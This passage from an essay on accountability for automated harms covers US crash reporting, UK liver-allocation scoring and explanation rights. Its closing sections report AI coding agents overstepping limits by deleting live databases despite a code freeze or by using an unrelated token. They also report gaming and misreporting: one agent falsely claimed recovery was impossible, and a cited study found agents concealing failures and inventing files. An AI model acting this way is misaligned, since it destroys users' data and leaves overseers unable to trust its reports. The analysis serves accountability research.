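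Under an outcome trigger, the regulator has to read many reports of crashes from which it learns nothing. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between mid-June and the end of 2025, and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its contacts with companies under the order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. These results seem to justify the work, since NHTSA expects most reports to take about 15 minutes to review.

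### What the American order requires

A company must report a crash within five calendar days of being notified if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved any vehicle hitting a *vulnerable road user*, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The same deadline applies to a crash involving an automated driving system if any vehicle had to be towed.

The system counts as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting because its software handed control to a human just before impact. "Notice" includes information from any source, such as a news story or a lawsuit, verified or not, and a company must report an allegation even if it disputes it.

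In June 2025, NHTSA extended the one-day deadline for companies to report the most serious crashes, because it forced them to keep staff on call at weekends while NHTSA's own follow-up often began several days later. NHTSA added that most companies contact it directly right after a notable crash. This is a weak safeguard, because Cruise also contacted NHTSA within hours of a crash but left out that its car had dragged a woman.

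The 2025 version also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. Suppose an automated car brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there and the driver behind bumps into it. The company doesn't have to report the crash if the damage is below $1,000 and it meets none of the criteria for a five-day report. NHTSA wanted to exclude crashes in which someone hits a stationary car, and says these "fender benders" seldom lead to anything it can act on. But the rule also excludes crashes that the software provoked, and a series of light rear-end collisions could be an early sign of the false alarms that led Uber to delay its emergency braking.

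When NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order in 2026, several people wanted it to require more, but NHTSA kept the text unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also rejected independent verification of reports, including a suggestion for cryptographic audit ledgers, which would serve much the same purpose as sending a regulator a hash of the crash file. NHTSA argued that verification would delay reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh.

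That is a good reason not to verify a report before the company files it, but it doesn't rule out checking a sample afterwards. NHTSA compares reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints, and it investigates some crashes itself. The current order expires in April 2028, and NHTSA is preparing a regulation to make it permanent.

### A Waymo report from Miami Beach

One evening in July 2026, a Waymo car was driving slowly north through Miami Beach, giving way to a pedestrian at the side of the road. A passenger car pulled out from the opposite kerb, and the Waymo stopped. The other car then began a U-turn and hit a cyclist coming the other way. The impact threw the bicycle into the front of the stationary Waymo, and the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries.

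The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving robots, copied this description from Waymo's report to NHTSA. Under the order's outcome trigger, Waymo had to report the crash because the cyclist went to hospital, even though, by Waymo's account, its car had stopped and another driver caused the injury. If the bicycle had not touched the Waymo, the order would have required a report only if the Waymo had contributed to the crash or someone alleged that it had.

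The public version gives the time as 8:56 p.m. but withholds the day and the street names. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's data page, explains that the agency removes information that could identify people, including the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. This protects the cyclist but makes it difficult for an outsider to find the police report, a witness or a street camera. Even finding the original entry takes some work, because The Machine Record gives two different report numbers for it and NHTSA's data file has no separate page for each report.

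The narrative leaves out most of what an outsider would need to decide whether the Waymo could have done better. It omits speeds, distances, when the software detected the cyclist, and how long the car had been stationary. An investigator might also want to know whether the other driver took the Waymo's stop as an invitation to turn, but the narrative has no information about this. If the driver did, the stop may have contributed to the crash, even if it was the right thing to do.

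Some of these gaps come from the form. It covers the vehicle, the road surface, what the car hit, whether the police investigated and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. It also has a field for available data, so NHTSA can learn that a recording exists and ask for it. But it has no question about whether the crash was avoidable or what else the car could have done.

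The order lets companies withhold more than Waymo did here by claiming confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. Companies are supposed to mark only the words that contain business secrets, and NHTSA keeps those words confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Electrek reported in 2025 that Tesla had withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in Austin. Without a narrative, readers can learn that a car and a cyclist collided, but not who was turning, who had stopped or who hit whom.

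### How complete the reports are

Most published reports will remain as the company wrote them in the first few days. A company must send an update when it receives materially new information about certain fields, but it has no duty to look for any. NHTSA expects updates to only 4 per cent of the five-day reports on automated driving systems. A company therefore creates more work for itself by investigating thoroughly, and readers of the public file can't tell which companies did so.

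Nobody outside the companies knows how many crashes are missing from NHTSA's crash data. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA predicted 5,425 reportable crashes a year for automated driving systems, almost six times the rate of reports it received in the second half of 2025. Growing fleets may explain part of the difference, but the gap still suggests that the agency has only a rough idea of how many reports it should be getting.

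The gaps are probably larger for Level 2 cars. Private motorists own most of them, so a manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains. A company whose cars send back detailed data can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are no safer. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 order for not addressing underreporting, and for no longer requiring a report when a Level 2 car is towed but the crash meets none of the other criteria.

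Reports can also be late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which it told the agency it had fixed.

Noah Goodall's *Comparability of driving automation crash databases* reviews five sources of data on automated driving and three on human drivers. The sources differ in how severe a crash must be to be included, and companies did not consistently report automated cars' crashes with little or no damage. The study covers earlier versions of the order, and the 2025 version deliberately excludes many of those crashes.

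NHTSA doesn't collect the number of miles each fleet drives, and it warns readers not to treat the crash reports it receives as a representative sample. The reports are good for finding individual crashes that someone should investigate, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies by safety.

### Investigators who don't assign blame

In aviation, an independent authority rather than the airline investigates serious accidents and writes the official explanation. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which nearly every country has joined, makes "the prevention of accidents and incidents" the sole purpose of an investigation and requires countries to keep the investigation separate from any proceedings about blame or liability.

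Annex 13 bars authorities from releasing cockpit voice recordings or witness statements for purposes other than investigating the accident, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely damage to current and future investigations. The reasoning is that pilots will say less if they expect their words to be used to prosecute them. Investigators can start work without a company admitting fault, and they can examine decisions made years before the accident.

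The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the road safety regulator, NHTSA, since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the company. It lets manufacturers and operators contribute technical staff to an investigation but bars their lawyers and insurers from taking part. Under this arrangement, its investigation of the Tempe crash produced a second-by-second timeline and a list of management failures that a five-day report to NHTSA would not have contained.

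No-blame investigation has limits. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, and it can examine only a small fraction of the crashes reported to NHTSA. It can recommend changes but can't order them. It also has to name a probable cause, and most people who read that the cause was an operator's failure to watch the road will take this as blame, regardless of the statute.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors who will apply the aviation model to self-driving cars. Under the Act, their purpose is to identify and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, not to establish blame or liability in a particular incident. They will have powers to enter premises, seize evidence and require people to provide information. Britain planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no record to judge yet. The minister who appoints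 them also authorises the cars, which could make it awkward for them to conclude that a car should not have been authorised.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or to withhold information they need. A company can therefore speak to an inspector who doesn't assign blame, but it risks prosecution if it lies to the regulator. The two rules work better together than either would alone, because an investigator who assigns no blame still depends on the company's data, as the NTSB depended on Uber's.

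### Whether reports should be usable in court

NHTSA assumes that a crash report takes two hours to prepare, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. A lawyer has good reason to be involved because the report will be public within weeks, and a sentence such as "the software detected the cyclist late" could turn up in a lawsuit. For the company, the safest narrative is accurate, short and free of analysis, much like the one from Miami Beach. A company may also keep the narrative thin to hide how its software works or to save time.

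One proposal is to bar the use of incident reports in lawsuits for damages, so that companies can be frank. American railways must report accidents to the government, and for more than a century federal law has barred anyone from using those reports in a lawsuit over the same accident. Individuals in aviation have a similar protection. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and the aviation regulator generally can't use those reports to punish them.

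The NASA system shows that protecting people who report mistakes can make them more candid, but this may not work the same way for companies. A pilot who reports a mistake risks her licence, and once immunity removes that risk, she gains nothing by staying silent. A robotaxi company with immunity from lawsuits would still risk its permit, share price and reputation. Cruise had all three at stake when it filed its reports.

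Evidence from railways doesn't strongly support immunity either. In 2005, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that railways had failed to report about a fifth of serious collisions at level crossings to a federal emergency line. The finding shows that an industry can have immunity for decades and still neglect its duty to report. It doesn't show that the protection failed, because the law protects written reports and the missing reports were urgent telephone notices.

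The main objection to a ban is that injured people need the reports. The cyclist in Miami Beach may have no memory of the crash and no access to Waymo's cameras, and might first learn from the report which recordings exist. NHTSA publishes the reports, so under a ban anyone could read the narrative online except the jurors deciding the case. Worse, a company could tell the regulator that its car had detected a pedestrian and tell the jury that it had not, and the pedestrian's lawyer could not show the jury the contradiction.

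Supporters of the ban can reply that injured people could still demand the logs and video through discovery and question the engineers under oath. But *Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much can go wrong when people depend on a company to find its own data. A dated statement to a regulator that the data exist would have helped those plaintiffs a great deal.

A law on company reports could adopt the compromise used for NTSB findings. Lawyers can't use the board's final report or its view of the probable cause in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Similarly, courts could still use a company's record of speeds, times, what the software detected and how the car moved after the impact, but not its own analysis of what went wrong or its ideas for preventing a repeat. The protection should end if the company left out or falsified a material fact.

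Even that protection might not add much. American courts already restrict the use of later safety improvements as proof of negligence or a defect, so a company that repairs its software after a crash isn't admitting fault. The company's written analysis of the crash could still be used against it, but NHTSA's form doesn't require one. Protecting the analysis would help only if NHTSA also began to require it, including the company's reasons for thinking that the harm was unavoidable.

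## Liver allocation in the United Kingdom: a choice that always leaves someone without

A health service that allocates donor livers faces forced choices as a routine part of its work, whereas a robotaxi meets them by accident. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list for a liver in the United Kingdom, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026). One donor's liver could suit many of them, but it can go to only one person, or sometimes two if surgeons split it. The others have to keep waiting, and some die. Of the adults who joined the list in 2023/24, 8 per cent died or left it within a year because their condition worsened, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

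NHS Blood and Transplant is the public body that runs organ donation. For many donated livers, it has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score since March 2018 to decide which patient gets the first offer.

### How the score works

A fair scheme could pursue at least three goals, as the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains. It could give priority to the sickest people (need), those who would live longest with the liver (utility), or those whose lives the liver would extend the most (benefit). A different person would get the liver under each goal. A working group compared the options and recommended benefit in November 2014, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

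The score is a statistical model, a set of equations that researchers fitted to the records of past patients. For each new liver, a computer takes 16 facts about every eligible patient, such as age and blood-test results, and six about the donor. It then makes two predictions and subtracts one from the other:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years. If a patient has a chance S₁(t) of being alive after t years with the liver and S₀(t) without it, the score is the area between the two curves from t = 0 to t = 5.

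Anna and Brian are invented patients, each assumed to have a constant yearly death rate h. Expected survival within five years is then (1 − e^(−5h))/h, and expected survival with no time limit is 1/h. The real equations are more complicated, but the subtraction works the same way.

| | Anna, 30 | Brian, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly death rate without a transplant | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Yearly death rate with one | 0.025 | 0.06 |
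| Expected survival within five years, without | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |
| Expected survival within five years, with | 4.7 years | 4.3 years |
| **Score** | **1.2 years** | **2.3 years** |
| Gain with no time limit | 33 years | 14 years |

Brian gets the offer. Without the five-year limit, Anna would have come first by a wide margin.

### Implausible scores for patients with cancer

The scheme uses separate sets of equations for patients with and without liver cancer, each fitted to different data. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model predicted longer survival without a transplant for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, so a cancer diagnosis could move a patient down the list.

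Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the model rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer in its first three years, leaving out a suspension during the pandemic. They suggest that past patients with cancer may have differed from those without it in other ways, such as being younger or healthier. Each set of equations could look reasonable by itself, and the problem showed up only when someone ran comparable patients through both.

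The transplant clinicians Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023), a letter to the same journal. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the clinicians argue that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower score for some of them, but it doesn't explain why cancer should increase a patient's predicted survival when everything else about the patient stays the same.

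NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the equations by then, in October 2022. In May 2023 it set the effect of being in hospital to zero in the equations for patients without cancer. The allocation policy of October 2025 still lists this among the 16 factors, with no note that it has no effect for most of the people scored. A patient who read the list would reasonably assume that being in hospital changed her place in the queue.

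### The five-year limit

In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group told the health service that counting only five years undervalued a transplant for younger people, who stood to gain decades. The developers had chosen five years because they lacked longer follow-up data.

Narayanan and colleagues point out that the limit also weakens the score as a measure of benefit. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival with a liver comes to about 4.5 years for almost everyone. Patients' scores therefore differ mainly because of the other prediction, how soon each would die without a transplant. In the example, Anna and Brian differ in expected survival by 0.4 years with a transplant and by 1.5 years without one. The scheme therefore measures mostly need, although its designers chose it because it balanced need against utility.

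Evidence from several sources indicates that younger patients lose out. A modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), found that older patients, even some not sick enough to qualify for the list, had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. Younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than people over 60, according to a 2023 report on agediscrimination.info. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

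There is still a good argument for putting Brian first. On the invented figures, his chance of dying within a year without a transplant is 36 per cent and Anna's is 14 per cent, so she is more likely to be alive when the next liver arrives. Suppose the patient who misses the first liver gets a second exactly a year later, if still alive. With no limit on the years counted, treating Brian first gives the two of them about 52.0 years of life in total, and treating Anna first gives 51.4.

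If the second liver takes more than about two years to arrive, the order reverses. The case for making Anna wait therefore depends on how long she will wait, which the score doesn't estimate because it compares a transplant now with no transplant at all. If a new patient like Brian joins the list every few months, Anna can keep coming second. PSC Support quotes a patient who received a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, and who was too ill to work by the second year.

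### The health service's reply

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make hard choices and that the scheme saves as many lives as possible. Its own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Attia, Webb and colleagues also acknowledge that deaths on the list had evened out across age groups, which benefits older patients.

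The table uses a longer series of data, from the ninety-month review, to show what happened to adults within a year of joining the list for a planned transplant. The few patients not accounted for in each row left the list for other reasons.

| Joined the list in | Got a transplant | Died or left because their condition worsened | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 19% |
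| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
| **Scheme starts, March 2018** | | | |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

The early improvement was large. Since the pandemic, fewer patients have received a transplant within a year than before the scheme, but the share who died or became too ill for one has mostly stayed below the old level. We would expect this if the formula is good at identifying the patients most likely to die soon. It also means that more of the other patients wait longer.

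The figures can't show how much of this is due to the score, because the health service replaced regional allocation with a national list on the same day it introduced the score. The national list by itself would have helped very sick patients in regions with few donors. The figures are also averages for all adults, so they can't be used to judge a complaint from young adults.

The health service then reviewed the scheme. According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response to the draft review from September 2025, the committee recommended a simpler score based on need, in which age would no longer be an unadjusted factor, as well as an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that usually begins in early adulthood, welcomed these recommendations but complained that earlier changes had not been implemented for more than five years.

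According to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*, the review was complete by December 2025, and Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford were to lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the critics who had reported the implausible cancer scores. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 paper, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the basis for offering livers.

### What was unavoidable and what people chose

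Under any formula, someone goes without each liver. Blood groups and body size also rule some patients out, whatever anyone decides. Almost everything else about the ranking is a decision:

- **The goal** is benefit, though most countries' schemes put the sickest first.
- **The period** is five years.
- **Quality of life** doesn't count. A patient whose itching makes sleep almost impossible gets no credit for it.
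- **Waiting time** counts only for patients with certain less common conditions. A random draw gives their list first call on 10 per cent of the livers that reach this stage.
- **Ties** go to the patient with the lower registration number, after the computer has compared scores to five decimal places.

Which livers the score covers is also a decision. It applies only to livers from donors who died of brain injury, and only after those livers have been offered to patients in the most urgent groups. Over seven and a half years, about 2,400 of some 6,600 transplants went to patients whom the score had ranked. When a donor's heart stopped first, the nearest transplant centre gets the offer and its doctors choose the recipient. Anna might therefore get a liver because a surgeon thinks she has waited long enough, and PSC Support says this route has been a lifeline for some of its members.

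Such a ranking can change quickly even when the shortage stays the same, as recently happened with hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week. The old rules had placed children behind adults, and children had waited five times as long.

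The shortage itself can be reduced. In July 2026 the body that advises the health service on treatments recommended a procedure that supplies a liver with oxygenated blood while it is still in the donor, which lets doctors use livers they would otherwise reject. The British Liver Trust expects it could allow hundreds more transplants. An earlier decision like this affects how often the hard choice comes up, just as a car's speed beside parked vans does.

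### What a patient passed over is owed

The shortage of livers explains why somebody went without one, but not why Anna did. Narayanan and colleagues recount the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whom the Financial Times interviewed in 2023. She found out by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and there was no appeal. When she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

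She got her answer from an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the cancer critique, had built with his team. It showed her how a patient like her would score, so she didn't need to follow the equations to learn that her age counted against her.

A patient in her position should at least be able to see her own score and the data behind it. A mistyped blood result could keep her from being offered a liver, and she is the person most likely to notice the error. She should also learn what would have changed the outcome and why the health service chose that formula. She can't expect to learn who received the liver, since that patient and the donor's family are entitled to privacy.

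Harm caused by a mistake should be explained separately from harm caused by scarcity. For eight days in September 2019, an untested change to the system altered how many patients appeared in the ranking. If a patient missed an offer because of that change, it would be false to blame scarcity, because the cause was a software error.

An appeal is harder to design than an explanation because it can't produce another liver. If Anna moves up the list, someone else moves down without having a say in her appeal. This is a reason to limit appeals to wrong data and circumstances the formula leaves out, and to apply each panel decision to every patient in the same position.

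### Legal rights to an explanation

Reports to a regulator describe incidents or groups of patients, whereas a right to an explanation belongs to the individual. European Union law has the clearest version of this right. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means.

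The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that the credit agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell her to what extent changes in her personal data would have led to a different result. If the agency claimed that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

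An answer of that kind for Anna might be, "With the same blood tests, you would have come first if you had been 60." She would learn more from that sentence than from the list of 22 factors. The list omits the five-year limit because it isn't a fact about a patient or a donor, but the limit is surely one of the principles the scheme applies to her data.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system, for a purpose listed in the Act, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right also covers decisions in which a human took part, so an organisation can't avoid it by having an employee approve the output. It applies only where other EU law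 doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86, like the Act's duty to report incidents, was due to start on 2 August 2026. But it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so it should have no practical effect before 2 December 2027. Even then, it might not apply to a liver allocation scheme. The list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare, but ranking people who are already eligible is arguably different. A lawyer could also dispute that a set of regression equations is AI.

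A patient passed over in Leeds or Edinburgh can't rely on these EU rules. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, including the right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. British courts may take the 2025 judgment into account but don't have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the related rules on automated decisions from February 2026. An organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it, let them respond and contest it, and provide a human to review it. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses health data. The UK has no equivalent of Article 86.

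Much therefore depends on whether a human is meaningfully involved in allocating a liver. The health service could point out that a surgeon decides whether to accept each offer, but the surgeon makes that decision for the patient at the top of the ranking. If that patient's team accepts, no doctor checks whether Anna should have ranked above him, so the decision not to give her the liver is effectively automated.

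The Equality Act 2010 gives her a different legal route. It forbids public services to treat adults worse because of their age, unless the treatment is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Preventing deaths on the waiting list is clearly a legitimate aim, and the fall in deaths after 2018 would help the health service's case. The five-year limit would be harder to defend as proportionate, because the service chose five years for lack of longer follow-up data and has now been collecting data for another decade.

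## Replit and PocketOS: software agents explaining the data they deleted

A software agent can write an explanation of what it did, unlike a liver-allocation formula, which leaves the people who run the scheme to explain its results to patients who were passed over. Two entrepreneurs, Jason Lemkin and Jer Crane, each asked an agent to explain itself after it had deleted a live database, and each published the answer. Neither deletion was a forced-choice harm, since the agent could have left the data alone.

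### Replit: a false claim that recovery was impossible

In July 2025, Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. He was *vibe coding*, which means describing an app in ordinary language and letting the agent write the code. He had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. SaaStr, the business-software community he founded, counted eleven warnings in capital letters.

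On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his production database, which held live data. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run a database command without asking and had wiped records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It also wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, according to Fortune.

The agent then wrote that nothing more could be done. Replit's rollback feature returns a project to an earlier saved state. According to Lemkin's posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent told him that rollback didn't work for databases and that the agent had destroyed every version of his database. Both statements were false, and the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented in its quick-start guide that rollbacks cover database changes.

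The false claim could have done more damage than the deletion. The data were still recoverable when the agent made it, but a user who believed it would have stopped looking for a backup and started again, after more than 100 hours of work on the app. Backups also expire. Customers on one Replit plan can restore a production database using seven days of history, according to the company's current help page, *Data recovery*. A customer on that plan who believed a similar claim for eight days would lose the chance to restore the deleted data.

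SaaStr wrote that the claim "nearly prevented data recovery" and treated it as part of an attempt to conceal the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave the more innocent explanation that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. That may be why the agent was wrong, but without the documentation, it should have written that it didn't know. Missing documentation also can't explain Lemkin's earlier complaints that the agent had invented data and misreported software test results.

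Outsiders can't settle this, because Lemkin published screenshots but not his full prompts or the sequence of events. NDTV reported that Masad promised a refund and a postmortem to establish what had happened, but Replit does not seem to have published the postmortem. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin later called the project a demo app, although the data in it were real.

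Replit had made the deletion possible by using one database for previews, testing and live use. Masad announced within days that the company was separating these uses. Separation protects the data better than a code freeze stated only in a conversation, because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and a weekend

Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence:

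1. The agent was working in staging, an area for testing changes before customers use them, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
3. The agent used the token to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command named a *volume*, a unit of storage.
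4. That volume held the live database. The database and its backups disappeared in nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, gave the company's reply the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He printed the same command as Crane and confirmed that Railway's servers had carried it out because the token was valid. Crane had complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. He also conceded a worse flaw, that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48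 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once.

The data had survived. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and Abdelwahab said the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on screen. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane said two days after the deletion that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

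PocketOS's customers therefore spent a day reconstructing records that still existed. Lemkin had received his false answer from an agent, while Crane saw a misleading screen and then waited more than 30 hours during which Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. A company that hosts other people's data should be able to answer that question much faster, since the customer's next decisions depend on it.

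Both men had reasons to present events in their own favor. Crane wrote before the recovery, had already contacted lawyers, and focused on the failings of Cursor and Railway. He said he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do, but he said less about having no recent backup outside Railway. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which puts the fault on the customer's side, and Railway's post also promotes the company's own tools for agents. Still, Abdelwahab's admissions are credible because they count against his employer.

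Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. Abdelwahab said the aim was to ensure that no single click can take a user straight to the "point of no return". If the delay had been in place in April, the agent's mistake would have caused an outage that Crane could have ended himself.

### What the "confession" can establish

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", then listed four faults. He presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing". But Futurism cautioned that his story relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis and so isn't fully reliable. The table separates what the two companies confirmed from what rests on the agent's text.

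| Claim | Who supports it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A valid token and one command deleted the volume | Crane and Railway | Already confirmed by both |
| The token gave access to the whole account | Crane and Railway | Already confirmed by both |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | Crane and the agent; Railway repeats it | The full conversation |
| The agent hadn't read Railway's documentation | The agent | The log of files and pages it opened |
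| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent | Any reasoning it wrote before the command |

The last row matters most for judging the agent, but it has the weakest support. The agent wrote its explanation after the deletion, in reply to a question that assumed it had done wrong. A language model could write the same text by rereading the conversation, whether or not any such guess had led to the command. Experiments also show that a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced its output. Abdelwahab also wrote that the agent had "decided" deletion was a reasonable step, but Railway's servers had received only the request.

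The agent also criticized itself too harshly on one point. Its main example of a broken rule was a quoted instruction never to run destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the command to Railway was not a git command. The agent plainly violated the rule's purpose, but not its wording. People tend to believe statements against the speaker's own interest because a person who admits a fault usually faces consequences. An agent faces none, so its self-criticism deserves no extra trust.

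The "confession" is still useful as a list of claims to check. If the log showed that the agent had opened Railway's page on volumes a minute earlier, one line would be false and the rest would look doubtful.

### How often agents hide a failed step

Lemkin and Crane noticed that something had gone wrong because their data vanished. A user is less likely to notice when an agent fails at a small step and reports success. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, named this *agentic upward deception*, after employees who hide bad news from their managers. They defined it as

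Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report, and τ is the full record of what it did. The function Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds when the report looks like a success but the record shows a failure. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

The researchers gave 11 language models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and sabotaged the tools or files. An honest agent only had to mention the problem. The table shows the share of runs in which agents did not mention it.

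| What went wrong | What the researchers counted | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file were broken | An answer with no mention of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file lacked the information needed | An answer with no mention of the gap | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similarly named one was not | Use of the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
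| There was no tool for downloading a file | No mention of the failed download | 72% | 30% to 97.5% |
| | An invented file saved in its place | 22.3% | 5% to 42.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | No mention of the failure | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |
| | An invented file saved in its place | 45% | 0% to 70% |

Some agents made up whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested names, and then analysed them as if they were real. According to the logs, the agents had access to the information about the failure. In one run, an agent searched for a drug's dose, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific number.

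GPT-5 did best on files that didn't exist, reporting the problem every time, which Guo and colleagues credit to OpenAI's work against deception. But the improvement did not carry over to a very similar task. When the download tool was missing, GPT-5 left out the failure in 72.5 per cent of runs, which is about average.

The researchers also tested whether different instructions would help three of the worst-performing models. Each cell shows the share of runs with an unreported failure or substitution, before and after the instructions were changed.

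| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi-K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| No second task after the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60% |
| No hints about what the file contains | 90% → 90% | 90% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70% |
| An explicit order not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25% | 83.3% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

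The explicit order helped most, but agents still left between a quarter and a half of the failures unreported. Removing the second task made agents somewhat more likely to report a failed download, but no less likely to invent the file.

The first row suggests that some of the headline rates measure obedience as much as dishonesty. If a user demands one letter from a multiple-choice list, an agent has nowhere to write that the file wouldn't open. That is a poor excuse for inventing an answer, but users can easily fix it by including a field for problems in any required format. The exact rates shouldn't be applied to current agents, because GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own, and the 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

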